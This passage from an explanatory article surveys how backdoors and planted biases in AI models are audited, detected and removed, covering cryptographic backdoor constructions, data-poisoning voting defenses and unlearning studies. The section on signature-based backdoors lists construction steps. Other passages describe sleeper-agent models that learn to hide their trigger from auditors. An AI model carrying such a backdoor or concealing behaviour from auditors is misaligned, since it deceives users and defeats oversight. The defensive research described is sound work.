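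Access to the weights helped less than the earlier game might suggest. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on models trained more strictly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often ignored useful tools or followed false leads, and sometimes had the right evidence but did not work out what it meant. A better investigator might therefore do more with the same access.

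The way a model learned the behaviour affected success rates more than most of the tools did. Some models had learned it from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The best tool succeeded in 82.6–86.6% of runs with the document-trained models. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

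A bias planted in pre-training would also come from documents, which is mildly encouraging, but it would be far more diluted. All 56 models had something to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would flag a clean model.

Auditors also find a planted bias more often when the model mentions it in its written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.79 between how often models with planted medical biases mentioned their bias and how often the audits succeeded. The auditing agent found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. An adversary who wants to hide a bias would presumably train the model not to mention it.

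### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 prompts and finds no biased answer. If the true rate of biased answers to such prompts is *p*, the chance of seeing none is:

P(no biased answers) = (1 − p)^10,000

If a model gives biased answers to about 0.03% of prompts of a certain kind, the chance that an auditor sees none in 10,000 randomly chosen prompts is about 5%. An auditor who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the model gives a biased answer to fewer than about three in 10,000 such prompts. The general rule is to divide three by the number of prompts tested. A service that handles ten million such prompts a day could still give up to about 3,000 biased answers.

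The calculation assumes that the grader recognises every biased answer. If it recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%. The calculation also works better for obvious failures than for a slight tilt, which may not be visible in any single answer and appears only when the auditor compares hundreds of pairs.

The most important condition on this limit is that the 10,000 prompts are a random sample of the requests the auditor cares about. If the sample has only English questions, the limit doesn't apply to Chinese ones, and in Kimi's case the difference between the two languages was large.

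The limit also doesn't cover how the model behaves when a message contains a trigger that was missing from the sample. Suppose one ordinary message in a million includes the trigger. A test of 10,000 ordinary messages would have about a 1% chance of including it. The auditor's conclusion about everyday use would still be correct, because the backdoor would almost never activate by accident, but an attacker who knows the trigger could activate it at will.

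Sending random phrases instead of ordinary messages doesn't solve this. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000^3, or 10^15, three-word phrases. At a million tests a second, trying each phrase once would take about 32 years. The auditor would also have to try each one in a setting where the behaviour could appear. A longer trigger, or one that depends on the subject of a whole conversation, would make an exhaustive search even less feasible.

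## Backdoors that inspection cannot find, and removal without detection

A tester who tries phrases at random could, in principle, hit the trigger. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can use cryptography to build a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will find, provided that standard cryptography is secure. For certain simple networks, they proved that reading every weight doesn't reveal the backdoor either.

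Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

### A backdoor that checks signatures

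The first construction uses digital signatures, the tool that developers also use to sign model files:

1. The trainer creates a private key and a public key.
2. The trainer treats every input as a message plus a small space that could hold a signature. In a loan application, the space might be the least significant digits of several figures.
3. The trainer adds a small network beside the original model. It uses the public key to check whether the space contains a valid signature of the message.
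4. Without a valid signature, the original model's answer goes through unchanged. With one, the added network substitutes whatever answer the trainer chose.
5. To use the backdoor, someone with the private key signs the message and writes the signature into the space.

A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. If forging takes about 2^128 attempts, a common design target, a machine making a trillion attempts a second would need around 10^19 years. Each message also needs its own signature, so a bank that caught one doctored application could not make another, whereas anyone who has seen an ordinary trigger phrase can reuse it.

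The added network need not be large, since for some signature schemes the check fits into four layers. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it, so someone who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, but still could not find an input that triggers it.

### What "undetectable" means

The formal definition compares two training procedures, an honest one and one that plants a backdoor. A tester receives a model from one of them, picked by a coin toss, and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every tester with a realistic amount of computing time:

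P(correct guess) ≤ 1/2 + ε

Here ε shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the keys get longer, so the best tester does essentially no better than a coin flip. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for testers who have all the weights.

The definition refers to a particular honest procedure, so a backdoor is easy to suspect if it is hidden in a kind of model that honest developers never produce. The definition also limits the tester's computing time, and a tester with unlimited time could find the backdoor.

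### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

The white-box proof covers networks with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the first-layer weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer can follow this procedure exactly, on the agreed data, and tamper only with the random numbers. The altered numbers look ordinary but contain a faint repeating pattern along the direction of a secret vector. Adding that vector to any input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the decision. To spot the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider hard enough to build encryption on.

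Replaying the training would not expose this backdoor if the auditor accepted the trainer's random numbers. Choi and colleagues' rule of deriving the random seed from the dataset would help, because the trainer could no longer choose the numbers freely.

The hidden backdoor in this construction gives the trainer no advantage over outsiders. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that an outsider can manipulate these models more effectively without the secret than the trainer can with it.

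Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction gives the trainer a provable advantage and covers deeper networks. It also holds against testers with unlimited computing time, because the honest and tampered weights have almost the same probability distribution. If the statistical distance between the distributions were 0.1, even a perfect tester would guess right only 55% of the time. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while barely changing the output, which could hide a dangerous item from a screening system. The proof requires a first layer of random weights that training does not change, and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink their inputs. The researchers tested the construction on small images of clothing.

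### How much of this applies to language models

The signature result applies most directly to a closed service. The provider can run an ordinary signature check on each input before it reaches the model, and return a different answer when the check succeeds. The user sees only text, so no set of test questions would reveal this.

The white-box results are much more limited for a downloaded model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof needs weights from a known random distribution, so that a tester knows what clean weights look like. Pre-trained weights have no such known distribution. Language models also train all their layers, which violates the condition that Bogdanov and colleagues' proof places on the first layer.

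*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) avoids these restrictions by assuming that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but reveals as little as possible about how it works. With a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, a backdoored network looks the same as one without a backdoor, even to someone who has all the weights.

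Text causes a further problem because a sentence has no least significant digits in which to put a signature. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in ordinary-looking text. If each choice between two synonyms, such as "big" and "large", carried one bit, a 512-bit signature would need 512 choices, so the trigger would be a document of several pages that reads normally.

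They call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider obfuscation of this strength far from practical. Developers of open-weight models don't obfuscate them today, so a release made of obfuscated circuits would arouse suspicion by itself. None of these proofs covers an ordinary open-weight language model trained on text in the usual way.

The theorems also don't cover an outsider who plants documents on the web, because the attacker in each proof controls the construction of the network or its random numbers. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, since statistical tests had already caught some of them. The theorems therefore don't show that scanning for an outsider's backdoors is hopeless, and they matter more to users who worry about the developer.

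### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described an older form of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson explained how an attacker could corrupt one:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a password known only to the attacker. The login program's source code stays clean.
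2. Make the compiler recognise its own source code too, and add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. Compile this version once, then delete the changes from the source.

From then on, anyone who uses the existing compiler to build a new one from clean source gets a corrupted compiler. Reading the source code doesn't reveal the flaw, because it survives only in the machine code.

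Something similar could happen to language models, because developers use older models to filter web pages, rewrite them and grade answers. A new model's published data and code could look harmless and still pass on an older model's preference, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. The copying is far less reliable than in Thompson's compiler, because the preference weakens from one model to the next, as it did in Vo and colleagues' experiments.

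Programmers later found a partial defense against backdoored compilers, called diverse double-compiling. They compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and check that the output matches the suspect compiler's binary bit for bit. This method has no obvious counterpart for language models, because two unrelated helper models would write different training text, and the finished weights would differ even if neither helper had been tampered with.

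### Cleaning without looking

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose cleaning a model without first checking it for a backdoor, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. If the procedure removes any backdoor and does not harm a clean model, the user never needs to know whether the model had one.

The idea comes from a trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 7 + 5 picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program three other questions:

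- 7 + 60 = 67
- 5 − 60 = 45 (because −55 wraps round to 45)
- 67 + 45 = 12 (the last two digits of 112)

The program never receives the question 7 + 5, so it doesn't matter whether that was one of the corrupted inputs. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers, the majority answer will be wrong only about 1% of the time.

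Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to models that predict a number from a list of features, where the true relationship is close to linear. To get a prediction for one input, the procedure queries the suspect model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates from its two answers. It repeats this and takes the median. It never uses the model's own answer for that input, which an attacker may have corrupted. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, and the basic version needs no new labelled data.

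The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- **The model is accurate on average.** The user can check this cheaply with a random sample.
- **The true answers follow a simple pattern of a known kind.** The proofs cover patterns close to linear functions, polynomials, and a class that includes shallow decision trees. The user has to assume this, and that the attacker can't influence the truth itself.
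- **The user knows how the inputs are distributed.** The procedure has to draw random inputs on which the model is usually right.

The linear version also amplifies small errors, roughly in proportion to the number of features. A credit score based on ten figures might still be usable. The proofs don't extend to chatbots, because nobody has a simple formula for a good answer to an open question. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present the proofs as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real systems.

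Whether a defender can catch a backdoor seems to depend on how complicated the model is allowed to be. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen trigger, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender can do this efficiently if the function belongs to a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. If strong obfuscation exists, the defender can't always win against arbitrary programs of reasonable size. A large neural network can represent very complicated programs, so it is probably one of the hard cases.

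Another approach is to add random noise to each input and average the answers, which cancels the effect of triggers that depend on tiny changes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger or corrupt the answers to every input near the target.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

A developer worried about poisoned documents can limit the influence of each one. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate slices, train one model on each and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each item to a slice, so a poisoned item can affect only one model, and so change only one vote. If the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, no set of *k* planted items can change the result as long as:

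k < (a − b) ÷ 2

If 1,000 models vote 700 to 300, 199 planted items cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Levine and Feizi's method also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), because a trigger in the question helps the attacker only if poisoned data trained a model to respond to it.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images in a simple dataset of handwritten digits, even against more than 500 planted images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, they could do so against only nine. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers an explanation. It conjectures that if a task needs at least *n* examples to learn and the dataset has *N*, no method can tolerate much more than about N ÷ n poisoned examples, and that voting comes close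 to this limit when it uses the most data-efficient way of learning. Language models need enormous amounts of text to learn, so the conjecture implies that they can tolerate only a very small share of poisoned examples.

To guarantee an answer against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, a developer would need at least 501 models, and with only 501, all of them would have to agree. Splitting Olmo 3's pre-training text 501 ways would give each model about 12 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with about 600 million weights, the smallest size Souly and colleagues tested. Pre-training might not cost more in total, since the developer would still process the same text once. But each answer would be much worse and would require running all 501 models, which together have about 300 billion weights, roughly nine times as many as the largest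 Olmo 3.

The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that one bad document is enough to corrupt a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 were too few. With five slices, the formula guarantees protection against only two bad documents, but 250 scattered at random would put about 50 in each slice, probably too few to plant Souly and colleagues' backdoor in any of the five models. An attacker would need perhaps 1,250 documents, or 750 if they knew the assignment rule and could aim at three slices. Running five models would cost five times as much as running one of the same size, which might be acceptable for important decisions.

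Voting suits questions with a short list of answers, such as whether to approve a loan. In open-ended writing, the models could vote on each next token, but they would often split between equally good continuations, leaving a small margin. Voting also depends on the developer being honest. If the user suspects the developer, they would need models from several developers, and those models will have trained on many of the same web pages.

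### What ordinary safety training leaves behind

Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors the researchers had planted in their models often survived standard post-training. The researchers tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model against it.

Adversarial training stopped the models from misbehaving on the prompts that the researchers had found, but the real trigger still worked. The models seem to have learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they would have looked safer to an auditor while keeping the same backdoor.

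In theory, an attacker can make a backdoor that further training cannot affect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights. A user would probably notice this, because fine-tuning the model on a new task would have no effect.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

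Two studies from 2026 had more success with a method in which the defender plants a backdoor in the suspect model, then trains the model to ignore it. The hope is that the model will also stop responding to backdoors the defender doesn't know about.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether different triggers affect a model in similar ways. They planted pairs of triggers that made a model obey harmful requests, and measured how each one shifted the model's internal activations. In the middle and later layers the shifts pointed in similar directions, even when one trigger was a word and the other a style of writing. Cleaning then took two short rounds of fine-tuning:

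1. The defender trains the model on 200 examples in which a made-up word, "BadMagic", unlocks harmful answers, mixed with ordinary refusals.
2. The defender trains it on 200 examples in which the same word leads to a refusal.

This took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The table shows the share of 99 harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not refuse when the attacker's trigger was present.

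| Attacker's trigger | Before cleaning | After fine-tuning on refusals alone | After the dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string of letters | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Results were similar for models from Alibaba and Mistral, with success rates between 0% and 3% after cleaning, though the Mistral model's answers to ordinary questions became slightly worse. The method also worked on models with 14 and 32 billion weights when the defender added the dummy backdoor during the same fine-tuning that planted the attacker's backdoor.

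The method depends heavily on guessing the attacker's goal. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the attacker's made it obey harmful requests, the attacker's trigger still worked 48–84% of the time. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different goals, but a language model can misbehave in too many ways to plant a dummy for each, and they call unknown goals an open challenge. They ran each experiment only once and tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, with 200 poisoned examples in the main tests.

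Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested a wider range of behaviours. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion weights and eight backdoors, which made a model switch to French or German, turn positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or say its name was Bob or Alice. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured what happened to the other seven. The unlearning took 20 training steps and about 200 triggered passages in all.

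In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text alone did not suppress it, and benchmark scores stayed within about a point of those of the models trained on clean text. But the Bob and Alice backdoors mostly survived the removal of any other type. Bouger and colleagues think a fixed sentence may rely on a more robust mechanism than a general change in style.

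Two of the models were from Gaperon, a French-English family whose developers had deliberately planted language-switching triggers during pre-training. The study is therefore one of the few to test removal of backdoors planted at that stage. In the larger model, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other. Removing a lower-case backdoor, which the team had added later, weakened both.

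All eight main triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd words in the middle of a sentence. One further test used a row of ten owl emojis as a trigger. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The team also found that removing one backdoor weakens another when it changes the model's activations in much the same way as removing the other directly would. A defender can't measure this for an unknown backdoor, because the comparison requires removing that backdoor first.

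Other methods edit the weights more directly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) searches for trigger-like tokens, locates the neurons that respond to them and switches those neurons off. On six models, this reduced the success rate of attacks by more than 95% in relative terms. It changed 0.1% of the neurons and preserved about 97% of normal performance. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a clean model on a small share of the data and merges its weights into the suspect model's. It also adds harmless background information to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. Attack success rates fell by up to 98%.

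These results make routine cleaning look worthwhile for a downloaded model, particularly against backdoors that switch off refusals. But even if known triggers rarely work after cleaning, an unknown one still might, and a user with no known backdoor to test can't measure the improvement.

### Whether cleaning reaches a slant without a trigger

A constant preference for one manufacturer is a different problem because the model has no separate triggered behaviour to compare with its normal behaviour. The dummy method trains the model to behave as it would without the trigger, but a model with a constant preference is biased even then. None of these 2025 and 2026 studies reports a test on a bias that is always active. Chen and colleagues include attacks they call "triggerless", but these still depend on a topic or a writing style.

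Merging with a clean model seems more promising when only one of the models has the preference, since averaging could dilute it. Chen and colleagues consider a user who supplies a pre-trained model and distrusts only the company that fine-tunes it. If the slant came from pre-training instead, a model cleanly fine-tuned from the same base would have it too. An unrelated model would avoid this, but averaging two models' weights generally makes sense only if they share a design and a common origin.

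Voting also fails when every slice of the data leans the same way. In the dam example, northern pages make up 90% of the text, so each of the five models would train on about 90% northern pages. They would give much the same slanted answer, so the vote would be nearly unanimous.

The oblivious method can remove a bias, but only where the true answers follow a trustworthy pattern. In the basic linear version, the cleaned prediction is close to the true line, but an attacker can still push it anywhere within the margin of error, which is enough for a slight, consistent bias. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore built a second version whose errors average out to zero, assuming that any noise in the true answers is benign. This version could correct a model that consistently undervalues houses in one district, but it could not help with a question such as whether a government is democratic,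 where no agreed formula gives the true answer.

For such questions, a user has to choose the subject and the reference, then train on balanced examples. This may work, since clean post-training removed most of the planted brand preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model. However, similar preferences survived clean post-training in Zhang and colleagues' models. The cleaning data can also introduce a new slant, so the user would need to run paired-prompt tests before and after cleaning, including on subjects the cleaning was not meant to affect.
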